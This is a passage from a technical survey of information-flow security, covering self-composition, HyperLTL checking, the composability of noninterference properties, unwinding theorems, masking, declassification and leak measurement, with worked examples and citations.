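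The difficulty of the proof also depends on the order in which the copies take their steps. If both copies of the array program move in lockstep, one may leave the loop in line 1 while the other is still counting. The difference between i and i′ then depends on the secrets, and the proof has to track it. Shemer and colleagues wrote an algorithm that searches for a convenient order and a proof at the same time. For the array program, it finds an order in which one copy sometimes waits for the other, so that i and i′ are equal at every step, which makes the proof simple.

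Self-composition is also useful for testing. *ct-fuzz* (2019) uses it to find timing leaks by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. The combined program exits without crashing if the two runs are not comparable, for example because their Low inputs differ. It crashes if they are comparable but an observer could tell them apart. A standard tool that looks for crashes can then find leaks, although failing to find one doesn't prove that the program is secure.

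### HyperLTL and what tools can verify

Self-composition doesn't work directly for generalized noninterference, which requires a further run to exist. Clarkson and colleagues introduced a logic called HyperLTL that can express both kinds of requirement. It extends linear temporal logic (LTL), a standard language for describing single runs, in which G means "at every step". HyperLTL adds ∀π, "for every run π", and ∃π, "there is a run π". Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, a survey that first appeared in 2023, writes the two definitions like this, where h is the High input, l the Low input and o the Low output:

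```
observational determinism:
    ∀π. ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′)

generalized noninterference:
    ∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. G ( (h_π ↔ h_π″) ∧ (l_π′ ↔ l_π″) ∧ (o_π′ ↔ o_π″) )
```

The symbol ↔ means that two values agree, → means "if ... then", and ∧ means "and".

An algorithm can decide whether a given finite-state system satisfies a given HyperLTL formula. The memory and time it needs depend mainly on how often the formula switches between ∀ and ∃. Observational determinism has no switch, and the memory needed to check it grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Generalized noninterference has one switch. Checking it takes memory polynomial in the number of states, and the known methods may take exponential time. Each further switch adds another exponential to the resources needed.

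To check that a set of requirements is not contradictory, a designer might ask whether any system could satisfy a given formula. This question is harder, and Finkbeiner reports that no algorithm can answer it for all formulas with the ∀-then-∃ pattern of generalized noninterference.

Tools have improved a lot since 2014, when Clarkson and colleagues called their own first algorithm impractical for real-world programs. *OmegaHyper* (Pacheco, 2026) compared six tools on 120 published benchmarks, run on a laptop with a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. Pacheco's own tool, also called OmegaHyper, settled 113 of the benchmarks, including 22 that neither of its two predecessors could.

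In one benchmark for OmegaHyper, a program with three threads compares a secret three-bit PIN with a number that counts down, and then publishes a result. The program is secure if, for every run in which all the threads keep getting turns, there is another run with a different PIN and the same result. If the countdown can start anywhere, the program leaks, because the last bit of the final result is 0 exactly when the PIN is 001. If the countdown starts below the PIN, the two numbers are never equal and the program is secure. OmegaHyper settled both cases in under a second, but the leaking version has 9,342 states if a tool lists them all, even though the secret is only three bits long.

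Some of the other tools use *bounded* checking, which examines runs only up to a fixed length. They are often faster when a short example settles the question, and they settled four benchmarks that OmegaHyper could not. However, they usually can't prove that no example exists. OmegaHyper settled 37 benchmarks that none of the bounded tools could, and 34 of those needed such a proof. Three benchmarks, with roughly 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ reachable states, were not settled by any tool.

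These results concern finite models. Finkbeiner notes that many available algorithms focus on finite-state hardware, and that software with an unlimited number of possible states remains a challenge.

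## Why can two secure systems form an insecure one?

The work of checking a whole system grows quickly with its size, so engineers would prefer to check the parts and infer that the whole is secure. Whether they can do so depends on the definition of security and on how they connect the parts. McLean (1996), in *A general theory of composition for a class of “possibilistic” properties*, traces the problem to Daryl McCullough's 1987 work. McCullough returned to it in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988).

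His negative result concerns generalized noninterference, which requires the High inputs of any run to be compatible with the Low events of any other. Several other versions are preserved under every kind of connection discussed below, so the general claim that noninterference does not compose is false.

### Two systems that count messages

UC Davis' *Lecture 13, April 27* (2026) demonstrates the failure with two systems, cat and dog. Cat counts the High messages it receives and sends. At some point it sends a public signal, stop_count, and publishes 0 if its count is even or 1 if odd. Dog counts in the same way but publishes its bit when it receives a stop_count from elsewhere. The example works if both systems can send High messages at any time before the count stops, even if they have received none.

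Cat satisfies generalized noninterference by itself. Suppose it receives two High messages, sends one, and publishes 1. If it had received only one message, it could still have published 1 by sending none or two. A Low user sees the bit but not the messages, and either value is compatible with any number of incoming messages. Dog satisfies the property by itself for the same reason.

Now connect them, so that cat sends all its High messages to dog and dog sends all its High messages to cat. Every message arrives as soon as it leaves, including stop_count. Outside users can send High messages to cat but not to dog. The table compares a run that contains one outside message with a run that leaves it out:

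| Event | Counts with the outside message (cat, dog) | Counts without it (cat, dog) |
|---|---|---|
| An outside user sends a High message to cat | 1, 0 | 0, 0 (no message) |
| Cat sends a High message to dog | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Dog sends a High message to cat | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Cat sends stop_count, and both publish | bits 1 and 0 | bits 0 and 0 |

Every message between the two systems adds one to both counts, so:

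```
cat's count = messages between cat and dog + messages from outside
dog's count = messages between cat and dog
```

The bits differ exactly when the number of outside messages is odd. A Low user who sees a 1 from cat and a 0 from dog therefore knows that someone outside sent a High message. Generalized noninterference requires another run with the same two bits and no outside message, but no such run exists.

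UC Davis also concludes that equal bits mean no High message came from outside. This is too strong, because two outside messages also leave the bits equal.

By itself, cat could always correct its count by sending one more High message. In the connected system, that message also raises dog's count, so the two bits still differ. Each system was secure alone because its High messages could vary without any visible effect, which is no longer possible once the systems are connected. Unlike the counterexample mentioned at the start, this leak does not depend on full buffers or waiting senders.

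### A leak that neither system had before

McLean describes another of McCullough's examples, in which two systems answer every High input with a High output. When a system handles a Low "cancel" signal, it may publish "nothing to cancel" if it has answered all its High inputs so far, but it doesn't have to. By itself, each system satisfies generalized noninterference, because any High inputs are compatible with both publishing the message and staying silent. The system may have answered them all before handling the signal, and the message is optional even then.

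Suppose we connect the systems so that the High outputs of each are the High inputs of the other. A High message from outside then passes back and forth between them forever, so one of them always has a message it hasn't answered, and they can't both publish "nothing to cancel". If a Low user sees "nothing to cancel" from both, she knows that no High input arrived.

Generalized noninterference ignores probabilities, so one might suspect that the two systems were already leaking in a way the definition doesn't capture. A malicious High program could flood one of them with inputs and make "nothing to cancel" less frequent. McLean excludes this by supposing that each system, used alone, is fast enough to answer every High input before it handles the cancel signal. It then publishes the message half the time, whatever the High program does, and leaks nothing. Once connected, the systems behave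 like this:

| What Low users see | No High input | Some High input |
|---|---|---|
| Neither system publishes the message | 25% | 50% |
| Only the first publishes it | 25% | 25% |
| Only the second publishes it | 25% | 25% |
| Both publish it | 25% | 0% |

McLean calculated that a High program can use this difference to send about a sixth of a bit each time. So connecting the systems can create a leak as well as make an existing one worse.

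Encryption gives an even simpler case. Consider a machine that does the following in each round, where XOR gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are equal:

```
1. choose a random bit k and send it on a High channel
2. receive a High bit m (a missing bit counts as 0)
3. publish k XOR m
```

For any m and any published bit, some value of k fits both, so the machine satisfies generalized noninterference. Suppose a second system holds a secret bit b, receives k from the machine, and returns k XOR b as m. The second system publishes nothing, so it can't leak anything to Low users by itself. But the first machine now publishes k XOR k XOR b, which equals b. The random bit k no longer hides the secret because the second system used k to compute its reply.

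### Product, cascade and feedback

In McCullough's examples, messages travel in both directions and Low users see outputs from both systems, so it isn't obvious which feature causes the leak. McLean separated three kinds of connection to find out:

- In a *product*, two systems stand side by side and exchange nothing.
- In a *cascade*, the output of the first system becomes the input of the second, and nothing returns.
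- In *feedback*, each system receives output from the other. In McLean's version, a user gives an input to a front-end system, which consults a back-end system before it replies.

These definitions are less restrictive than they look. McLean can add a trivial system that outputs whatever it receives, which lets outside users communicate with both systems. Products and feedback are then enough to build any general connection of two systems.

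He then compared four properties, each of which requires certain further runs to be possible. The last three columns show whether the combined system has the property if both parts have it:

| Property | What must also be a possible run | Product | Cascade | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | All High events of one run with all Low events of another | yes | yes | yes |
| Noninference | Any run with all its High events removed | yes | yes | yes |
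| Generalized noninterference | The High inputs of one run with the Low events of another; High outputs may change | yes | yes | not always |
| Generalized noninference | Any run with its High inputs removed; High outputs may change | yes | yes | not always |

Suppose one system adds its High and Low inputs and sends the sum on a High channel. A second system multiplies that sum by the same Low input. Both also pass the Low input on unchanged. If the High input is 3 and the Low input is 2, the cascade produces a High output of 10 and a Low output of 2. If the High input is 4 instead, the High output is 12, but the Low output is still 2. Both systems satisfy generalized noninterference, and so does the cascade.

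The general argument for cascades relies on messages moving in only one direction. If we change the High inputs of the first system, it may have to change its High outputs to keep its Low events the same. The second system then receives different High inputs, but it also satisfies generalized noninterference, so it can accept them without changing its own Low events. The second system sends nothing back, so the first needs no further changes.

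With feedback, the second system's correction may change what the first receives, which may require another correction, and so on. McLean shows that continuing in this way proves too little:

```
what the corrections give:  for every time i, two runs that fit together up to i
what the proof needs:       two runs that fit together at every time i
```

The first statement doesn't imply the second, because each pair of runs may stop fitting just after time i.

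Separability avoids the problem because it fixes the High outputs as well. Suppose we take two runs of the connected system and, in each part, combine the High events of the first run with the Low events of the second. The High messages between the parts still match because they all come from the first run, and the Low messages match because they all come from the second, so no correction is necessary. Noninference similarly avoids the problem because the Low messages still match after we remove all High events from both parts.

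Where the table has "not always", some pairs of systems still keep the property when composed. For example, McLean describes a system that echoes its Low input and answers every High input with a random High output. Two copies connected by feedback still satisfy generalized noninterference. But to show this, one must know what the systems do, whereas a "yes" entry holds for any pair of systems with the property.

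McLean notes that the 1982 definition is equivalent to noninference for deterministic systems that never produce a High output without a High input. His positive composition results for noninference therefore also apply to the 1982 definition for such systems.

### When feedback does no harm

Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved McCullough's conjecture that connecting systems without feedback preserves generalized noninterference. They also showed how to connect systems with feedback while preserving it.

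The example of cat and dog shows why removing feedback helps. If dog sent its High messages to a printer instead of to cat, it could correct its count by printing one more page, without affecting cat's count. Every pair of bits would then be compatible with any number of outside messages.

Another remedy is to delay High messages between systems. In the version that UC Davis teaches, such a message must not arrive until after the next Low input or output. Suppose cat sends dog a High message just before stop_count. Cat counts the message, but dog doesn't, because it arrives after the count has stopped. The bits can now differ even if nobody outside has sent anything, so a difference no longer reveals an outside message.

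*Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* (Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, 2014) reports Zakinthinos and Lee's result that composition also preserves generalized noninterference if every feedback loop passes through at least three systems.

To see how it might work, we can add a third counter between dog and cat, so that High messages travel from cat to dog, then to the third counter, and back to cat. Cat sends stop_count to dog, and dog then sends its own stop signal to the third counter. Between these two signals, the third counter can send one more High message to cat. Cat has already stopped counting, so the message changes only the third counter's bit.

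The order of the signals is essential. If a single stop_count reached all three systems at once, every internal message would add one to exactly two counts. The sum of the three published bits would then be odd exactly when the number of outside messages was odd, and the leak would return. A theorem about longer loops therefore has to exclude such a broadcast. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) excludes it by defining composition so that no two systems may share an input.

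### Restrictiveness

McCullough also proposed a stronger property, *restrictiveness*, which survives every connection, including feedback. UC Davis states it for a machine whose states fall into groups that look the same to Low users. Calling two states in the same group equivalent, the conditions are roughly:

1. The machine can process any input in any state.
2. High inputs lead only to equivalent states. If the machine receives the same Low inputs in two equivalent states, it ends in equivalent states.
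3. If the machine can change state by sending High outputs, it can make an equivalent change from any equivalent state, perhaps with different High outputs.
4. If the machine can send a Low output, it can send the same one from any equivalent state and end in an equivalent state, perhaps with different High outputs before and after it.

Dog fails this test. Suppose its count is even and one High message makes it odd. Under condition 2, the states before and after the message must be equivalent and must remain equivalent if a stop_count arrives next. But dog must then publish 0 in one case and 1 in the other, which breaks condition 4. Generalized noninterference allowed dog to correct its count before stop_count arrived, but restrictiveness requires a machine to be able to make its corrections afterwards.

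The encryption machine fails for a similar reason. It has already sent k when it receives m, so it can't choose another k to keep the published bit the same. A machine that received m first, then chose and sent k, would pass. Connecting it to the system that holds b would also be safe, because that system could no longer base its reply on the current k.

Restrictiveness still holds under feedback because a correction by one machine can't force a visible change in the other. If the first machine sends the second a different High input, condition 2 ensures that the second moves to an equivalent state, from which it can still produce the same Low outputs.

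The drawback is that dog fails restrictiveness even if nobody connects it to cat. McLean considers the property complicated and points out that engineers don't need it if they use only products and cascades, where generalized noninterference is enough.

Johnson and Thayer's *forward correctability* is another property that all connections preserve. *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002) formulates it as generalized noninterference plus extra conditions on High inputs that come immediately before certain visible events. These conditions address the weakness in dog, where a High message just before stop_count left no time for a correction.

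But a program can leak even if it satisfies a property that survives composition. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld give the example of a program that keeps reading High inputs and publishes a 0 as soon as it finds none waiting. They call it the extortionist, because it stays silent only while High users keep supplying inputs. The program satisfies forward correctability because that property is defined over finite runs, and after any finite silence the 0 could still come next. It violates their own definition, which covers infinite runs.

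### Why separability excludes useful systems

Separability requires every possible High history to be compatible with every possible Low history, as if the High and Low users had two separate computers. It is simple and very secure, but it forbids harmless influence from Low to High. Zakinthinos and Lee describe a system whose only High activity is to copy all Low outputs to a High device for archiving. No secret reaches Low users, but the system is not separable because the archive from one run doesn't match the Low outputs of another.

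McLean replies that the restriction is less severe than it seems, since High users can be allowed to read the Low channels directly. But he accepts that a separable system can't record Low events in an audit file and send the file out on a High channel. By contrast, *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions* calls it unrealistic to expect practical systems to be separable.

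Separability also rules out the safer encryption machine, which receives m before it chooses k. Its published bit always equals k XOR m, so we can't combine k and m from one run with the published bit from another. Low users learn nothing about m from the published bit, but separability also protects the High output k.

The archive also fails noninference. If we remove all High events from a run, the Low outputs remain but the archived copies disappear, and the system can't produce such a run. Yet noninference can also be far too weak. A system might publish either 0 or 1 when it receives no High input, but publish the High input whenever it receives one. Every Low output is also possible without any High events, so the system satisfies noninference even though it publishes every secret it receives.

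UC Davis describes a related property that it calls *strong noninterference*. It combines a weaker requirement, deducible security, with a ban on High outputs that no High input has caused. Deducible security alone isn't generally preserved under composition, but strong noninterference is. The ban has the familiar drawback of excluding a system that only copies Low inputs to a High output.

Zakinthinos and Lee tried to keep the strength of separability while allowing the archive. Their *perfect security property* has two requirements:

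1. Any run must remain possible if we remove all its High events.
2. At any point after the last High event in a run, we must be able to insert any High event that the system could perform there, without changing the later Low events.

The second requirement lets High events depend on all earlier events, including Low ones, so the system may archive a Low output after it occurs but need not be able to archive it beforehand. Zakinthinos and Lee prove that composition preserves the property, and argue that any weaker property would let some information flow from High to Low.

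That last claim depends on a strict idea of information flow, which covers everything High users do, not just their inputs. Cat violates the perfect security property on its own. If it sends one High message and publishes 1, removing the message leaves a count of 0 and a published 1, which is impossible. Generalized noninterference accepts cat because it protects only High inputs, and cat's own High messages may contain nothing worth protecting. Anyone who wants to protect only inputs may find the perfect security property too strict.

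### Restricting the connection

A designer can also restrict how components connect instead of strengthening the requirement on every component. Mantel's framework covers both approaches and unifies many of the earlier results. He breaks information-flow properties into simpler conditions on which events one must be able to insert or delete, then uses a single lemma to show when those conditions carry over to a connected system.

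The lemma generalizes a method that Johnson and Thayer used for forward correctability. They "zip" a run of one component together with a run of the other by matching the messages the components exchange. Mantel also used this approach to find a property that is weaker than forward correctability but is still preserved under composition in general.

Mantel also shows that restricting how components connect can make a system secure even if nobody has proved the components secure separately. In the simplest case, some components handle only High events, others handle only Low events, and the two groups are not connected. The system then satisfies most information-flow properties because no High event can affect a Low component. He shows that the same can happen under less obvious conditions.

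He wants such theorems because different teams may build the components of a large system, and vendors are often unwilling to reveal how their products work. A theorem that needs only the components' certified properties and a diagram of their connections is then much more useful than one that requires the details of every component. McLean's general theorem about feedback requires such details, because to apply it one must know whether one system has a run that fits a particular run of the other.

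### A failure without any messages

Avoiding feedback is not enough to preserve every version of noninterference. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld studied *progress-insensitive noninterference*, which stops secrets from changing the content of public outputs but allows them to affect whether a program continues. For example, a program may get stuck in a loop if a secret has a certain value. Tools allow this because preventing it would require strict limits on loops. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld list JSFlow, Jif, Paragon, FlowCaml, SPARK Examiner and the sequential version of LIO as tools that enforce this condition.

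Their counterexample consists of two short programs that exchange no messages:

```
program A:  read a secret number h
            if h is even, publish 0

program B:  publish 1
```

Program A publishes 0 if h is even and nothing if h is odd. This satisfies the progress-insensitive condition, which treats a missing output as one the program has not reached yet. Two sequences of public outputs are compatible if one is the beginning of the other, and an empty sequence is the beginning of every sequence. Program B never uses a secret.

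When the programs run in parallel under a *fair* scheduler, which keeps giving each program a turn, Low users may see 0 followed by 1 if h is even, but they see only 1 if h is odd. The sequence "1" is not the beginning of "0, 1", so the combined system violates the condition. Program A leaked only by staying silent, but program B's output shows that the system is still running.

The same pair passes if the scheduler may be unfair. When h is odd, the scheduler can postpone program B forever, so Low users see nothing, and an empty sequence is again compatible with "0, 1". Parallel composition preserves the progress-insensitive condition in this setting because programs may starve, and most people would not want to rely on a guarantee that depends on starvation. Under fair scheduling, even products and cascades fail to preserve it, so feedback is not the cause.

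Under the stricter *progress-sensitive* condition, secrets may not affect whether a public output appears, so program A fails it from the start. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld prove that parallel composition preserves this condition with or without fairness, and that products, cascades and feedback between components preserve it too. One exception is a direct loop that immediately returns each output to the program that sent it. The returning message can put the program back into a state where it must send another High message, so a pending public output is never sent. A buffer solves this by holding the message until the program is ready for it.

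Program B satisfies the stronger, progress-sensitive condition, so a single component with only the weaker guarantee can make the whole system insecure. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld can rule this out in general only if each component with only the weaker guarantee uses security levels that no other component uses.

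## When do secure steps add up to a secure sequence?

Approving actions one at a time requires a condition on single actions that guarantees every sequence is secure. In *Unwinding and Inference Control*, Goguen and Meseguer (1984) found such a condition for machines with High and Low users and proved that it is both necessary and sufficient. The condition applies to one machine performing one action after another, so the problem of feedback between systems doesn't arise.

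### The unwinding theorem

Rushby's version of the theorem begins by grouping the machine's states. Two states s and t are in the same group, written s ~ t, if they look alike to the Low user. If step(s, a) is the state that follows s after action a, the three conditions are:

```
output consistency:  if s ~ t and a is a Low action,
                     then a returns the same output in s and in t

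step consistency:    if s ~ t, then step(s, a) ~ step(t, a)

local respect:       if a is a High action, then s ~ step(s, a)
```

Whoever writes the proof chooses the groups, and has to consider what the Low user will see later as well as now. Suppose a High user can schedule a public announcement for tomorrow. Today the Low user's screen is the same whether or not an announcement is scheduled. But if we put those two states in one group, step consistency will fail when the announcement appears.

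To prove the theorem, imagine two copies of the machine that start in the same state. The first performs a whole sequence α, and the second performs only purge(α), the same sequence without its High actions. The two copies look alike at the start. Suppose they still look alike at some later point, and take the next action in α:

- If it is a Low action, both copies perform it. By step consistency, their new states look alike.
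- If it is a High action, only the first copy performs it. By local respect, its new state looks like its old one, and therefore still looks like the second copy's state.

By induction, the copies look alike after any sequence. If the Low user then performs an action, output consistency ensures that both copies return the same result, which is Rushby's definition of noninterference.

We can check the three conditions on the two machines with Heidi and Lucy. Let two states look alike to Lucy if they have the same Low bit. In the second machine, Lucy's commands return the Low bit and change it in the same way whatever the High bit is, and Heidi's commands never change it. All three conditions hold, so the machine is secure for every sequence. In the first machine, Heidi's xor1 flips the Low bit, which violates local respect.

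The proof resembles that of the Basic Security Theorem, which McLean criticized because the same induction works for a bad definition of a secure state. His objection applies less to the unwinding theorem because its conclusion doesn't mention the groups. If we put all states in one group, step consistency and local respect hold trivially, but output consistency fails as soon as any Low output varies. So a bad choice of groups can only leave us without a proof.

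Engineers have applied the method to real systems. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) surveys machine-checked proofs of information-flow security for operating-system kernels, hypervisors, web browsers and other systems. Such proofs do not all guarantee the same thing. *Noninterference specifications for secure systems* (Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues) compares eleven verified systems, all single-threaded, and identifies four kinds of specification. Three of the systems used only output consistency and step consistency, leaving out local respect. Without local respect, a Low user may be able to tell that a High user acted, although the High data stay protected.

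Some of these specifications also make the groups part of the definition of security. This removes the protection against a bad choice of groups, so someone has to inspect them by hand. Nelson and colleagues warn that they can be hard to write and audit.

### Why a run-time check can't test these conditions

Output consistency and step consistency compare pairs of states, but a check that runs alongside the machine has access only to the current state. For example, if an action books a meeting room based on the length of the list of redundancies, the check would have to work out which room the action would book if the list were shorter.

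Someone who can read the action's code can do this in advance, for all pairs of states at once. Users may then perform the action as often as they like and in any order. Local respect is easier to check, since it compares the states before and after a single step. A run-time check could test local respect on the current state if it had a way to determine which states look alike.

The theorem also takes the sequence of actions as given. Suppose we model the office agent's work as three actions: a High action that reads the list, a Low action that books the large room, and a Low action that books the small room. All three can meet the conditions, and the machine is then secure for every fixed sequence. But the agent carries the length of the list in memory, outside the model, and uses it to choose which room to book. To catch the leak, we must include the agent in the machine or label everything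 it does after reading the list as High.

### Two harmless outputs that reveal a secret

Suppose a machine holds a secret bit h and a hidden bit r, which it set by tossing a fair coin. One action publishes h XOR r, and a later action publishes r. There are four possible cases:

| h | r | First output (h XOR r) | Second output (r) | XOR of the two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
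| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each output on its own is a fair coin flip, whatever the value of h. Cryptographers call this *perfect secrecy*, which *A Probabilistic Separation Logic* (2019) defines as independence between the secret and what an observer sees. But the last column always equals h, so anyone who sees both outputs knows the secret.

This machine fails the unwinding conditions, but so does a machine that has only the first action. A Low user can't tell the four starting states apart, and the first output is 0 in two of them and 1 in the other two, so output consistency fails. (If the machine wrote the bit to a public file instead of returning it, step consistency would fail.) Rushby's theorem doesn't account for probability, so the first action fails the conditions even though the coin hides h.

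A designer might therefore prefer a weaker condition that accepts an action if its output has the same probabilities for h = 0 and h = 1. Both actions pass this test in either order, but together they leak the whole secret.

Comparing each output with h alone is a mistake because the Low user also remembers what she saw before. If the first output was 1, only the two middle rows of the table remain possible. In those rows r is 1 exactly when h is 0, so for a given h the second output is no longer equally likely to be 0 or 1.

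McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow* (1990), considered a condition with the same weakness and repaired it. In his notation, Lₜ stands for the Low values at step t and Hₜ₋₁ for the High values one step earlier:

```
too weak:  p(Lₜ | Hₜ₋₁) = p(Lₜ)
repaired:  p(Lₜ | Hₜ₋₁, Lₜ₋₁) = p(Lₜ | Lₜ₋₁)
```

Under the repaired condition, the High values must not help someone who already knows the last Low value to predict the next one. Suppose the High value h is 0 and the first output was 1. The second output is then certain to be 1, but someone who knows only the first output would give it a probability of one half if both values of h were equally likely to begin with. The two probabilities differ, so the machine fails the condition. But McLean found the repaired condition too strict. In his example, a system must write each value to a High audit file before writing it to a Low file. The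 audit file then helps to predict the next Low value, although it doesn't influence that value and no secret leaks. He therefore proposed a condition that uses the complete history of High and Low values. Someone who knows all the earlier Low values may be able to work out what the audit file contains, in which case the file wouldn't improve their prediction. He left open whether this solves every such case.

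There is also a way to keep the comparison of pairs of states and still give credit for the coin. We match each state with h = 0 to one with h = 1 and require matched states to produce the same outputs. Since both values of r are equally likely, we may match equal coins or opposite ones:

| How we match the states | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Same r | differs | same |
| Opposite r | same | differs |

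*A Monadic Framework for Relational Verification* (2017) uses the second kind of matching to prove that the one-time pad, an encryption scheme built on the same idea, keeps a message secret. The proof fails if the machine ever publishes r, because then neither matching makes both outputs agree. Machines with coins can still be proved secure action by action, but all the actions have to share one matching, whereas the weaker test allowed each action to have its own.

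### Masked secrets in software and hardware

This technique for hiding a bit is used in practice. A cloud provider can see which memory addresses a program reads, even if the contents are encrypted. *A Language for Probabilistically Oblivious Computation* (Darais, Sweet and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that stores two values in slots 0 and 1 and swaps them if a hidden coin shows 1. To fetch value number s, where s is secret, the program reads slot s XOR the coin, so the provider sees only a random-looking slot number.

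The checker for their programming language lets a program reveal each coin only once, but they found that this rule was not enough. A program can toss two coins and build a new bit by taking the first coin if it shows 1 and the second coin otherwise. The new bit is 1 three times out of four, so it hides a secret badly, even though the program has revealed no coin twice. The checker therefore also tracks which random bits are independent of one another. An earlier language, ObliVM, did not check independence and accepted programs that leak.

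Hardware designers use a more general form called *masking* against attackers who can measure what happens inside a device. Masking splits a secret into several random shares that add up to the secret, while any smaller selection of them reveals nothing (Kura and Takashima, 2026, *Formal Verification of Probing Security via Conditional Independence*). The bits h XOR r and r are two such shares. In *Glitch-Resistant Masking Revisited*, Moos, Moradi and colleagues mention a masking scheme by Rivain and Prouff that Coron and colleagues successfully attacked as a whole, even though its components were individually secure.

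A common remedy is new randomness. If the second action published a newly tossed coin instead of r, the two outputs together would reveal nothing about h. *Fresh Masking Makes NTT Pipelines Composable* (2026) applies this remedy to circuits for post-quantum cryptography, which process data in stages. It contains a machine-checked proof that a new, independent mask at every stage keeps the values in each stage uniformly distributed. This uniformity is the main ingredient of security against an attacker who can observe one value at a time. According to the paper, known vulnerabilities in a design called Adams Bridge result from the absence of such masks between stages.

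### Running one program after another

So far the steps have been single actions, but a step can also be a whole program that runs to its end before the next one starts. Noce (2016), in *Conservation of CSP Noninterference Security under Sequential Composition*, studied this case in Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), Tony Hoare's theory of interacting programs. With the help of a proof assistant, he proved that "P, then Q" is secure if P and Q are both secure and two further assumptions hold:

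1. Secret events can't affect whether P reaches its end.
2. When P is able to end, it can't do anything else instead.

The theorem extends to a list of programs of any length if every program except possibly the last meets the second assumption, along with a technical condition that Noce expects any realistic process to meet. A companion work, *Noninterference Concurrent Composition*, proves a similar result for programs that run side by side.

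Noce gives a counterexample for each assumption. In the first, P waits for a High event and then ends, and Q performs a Low event:

```
P then Q can produce:    nothing  |  High  |  High, Low
P then Q can't produce:  Low
```

Each program is secure alone under a policy that lets the High event affect P's ending but doesn't let it affect the Low event, because P produces no Low event and Q has no High event. But when they run in sequence, Q can't start until P has ended, so a Low user who sees the Low event knows that the High event has happened. She would learn nothing if Q could always start.

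In the second counterexample, P may end immediately or perform a Low event first, and Q performs a High event:

```
P then Q can produce:    nothing  |  Low  |  High  |  Low, High
P then Q can't produce:  High, Low
```

Here the Low event is possible until the High event occurs. After that, P is over and the Low event can no longer happen. A Low user who tries and fails to perform it can infer that Q has started. If P had to perform its Low event before ending, the High event could not rule it out.

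Noce's model records the order of events but not how long they take, so a real program has to meet a stricter version of the first assumption. *Information Flow Type Systems* (Jia, 2025) describes a password checker that compares one character at a time and stops at the first wrong one. An attacker who times the checker can tell how many leading characters were right, and can therefore guess the password one character at a time. For a password of eight lowercase letters, this takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 attempts, whereas trying whole passwords could take about 209 billion.

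### Permitted releases that add up

Each attempt at the password reveals only a little, but many attempts together reveal more. With declassification, too, the permitted releases may together reveal something nobody meant to permit.

Suppose a payroll office is allowed to publish the total salary of any team. In May, it publishes a total of 500,000 a year for a team of ten. Ana then leaves, nobody else's pay changes, and the June total is 452,000. Each total hides the individual salaries, but the difference shows that Ana earned 48,000.

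Goguen and Meseguer also discussed this problem in their 1984 paper, where they called it *inference control*, meaning that a system should prevent people from combining authorized information to infer unauthorized information. They remarked that it is not closely related to unwinding, and how later unwinding theorems treat declassification shows why.

To allow the office to publish totals, we can use a policy in which secrets may pass from High users to the office and from the office to Low users, but never directly from High to Low. Step consistency is too strict for this policy, because publishing a total makes a visible difference between states that looked alike to the Low user. Nelson and colleagues describe the usual replacement:

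```
weak step consistency:  if s and t look alike to the Low user
                        and also to whoever performs a,
                        then step(s, a) and step(t, a)
                        look alike to the Low user
```

The office can see the salaries, so two states with different salaries don't look alike to it. The condition therefore doesn't restrict what the office publishes, and an office that published every salary would satisfy it, as would one that published a single total. It guarantees that secrets can reach Low users only through the office. Rushby makes the same point about an encryption device in his report and treats what the trusted components must do as a separate problem.

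Other definitions track what an observer knows. *Very Static Enforcement of Dynamic Policies* (2015) represents this knowledge as the set of secrets compatible with everything she has observed. The set shrinks as she learns more, and the policy limits how small it may become. After the observer sees the May total, many values for Ana's salary are still possible, but after she also sees the June total, only one is. A policy that requires several values to remain possible would allow either total but not both.

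This approach is awkward when permissions change. Suppose the office was allowed to publish individual salaries last year but no longer is. Readers still remember the old figures, so a limit on their total knowledge would treat last year's permitted release as a violation today. *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies* (2015) avoids this problem by comparing what the observer knows just before and just after each event. The masked bit still fails this kind of test, because an observer who remembers the first output learns more about h from the second.

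A system can enforce such a limit while it is running. *Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (2017) describes a check that calculates how probable a secret is, given the answers a user has already received, and compares that probability with a threshold. Such a check needs a record of earlier answers and a model of what the user believed at the start. If she knows more than the model includes, perhaps because a colleague showed her the May total, the calculated probability will be too low.

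### Measuring the total

Instead of modelling what each user knows, we could measure how much each release reveals and add up the amounts. A common measure is *mutual information*, written I(S; O). It is the average number of bits by which seeing the output O reduces an observer's uncertainty about the secret S. The *chain rule* gives the total for two outputs:

```
I(S; O1, O2) = I(S; O1) + I(S; O2 | O1)
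```

The last term is what O2 reveals to someone who has already seen O1. For the masked bit, if h is equally likely to be 0 or 1:

```
I(h; h XOR r)      =  0 bits
I(h; r | h XOR r)  =  1 bit
total              =  1 bit
```

Measuring each output separately and adding the results gives 0 + 0 = 0, although the machine has revealed everything. The total can also be too high. If a machine publishes h twice, the separate measurements add up to two bits, but the machine has revealed only one.

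Adding up the leaks measured separately for each release gives a safe upper limit on the total if each release uses its own randomness. The outputs are then independent once the secret is fixed, so the second can't reveal more to someone who has seen the first than it would reveal by itself. A cruder limit holds without this assumption, because n published bits can never reveal more than n bits. For the masked bit, that limit is two bits, which is a safe overestimate.

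Mutual information is an average, so it can understate a rare but severe leak. Suppose a program publishes a random 20-bit secret in one run out of a thousand and an error message in the others. It reveals an average of 20/1000 = 0.02 bits per run, even though the run that publishes the secret reveals all 20 bits.

*Differential privacy* limits the worst case instead. It applies to randomized releases from a database about people, for instance a payroll total with some random noise added. Let D and D′ be any two databases that differ in one person's record, and let O be any set of possible outputs. A release M has the guarantee ε if:

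```
Pr[M(D) is in O]  ≤  e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in O]
```

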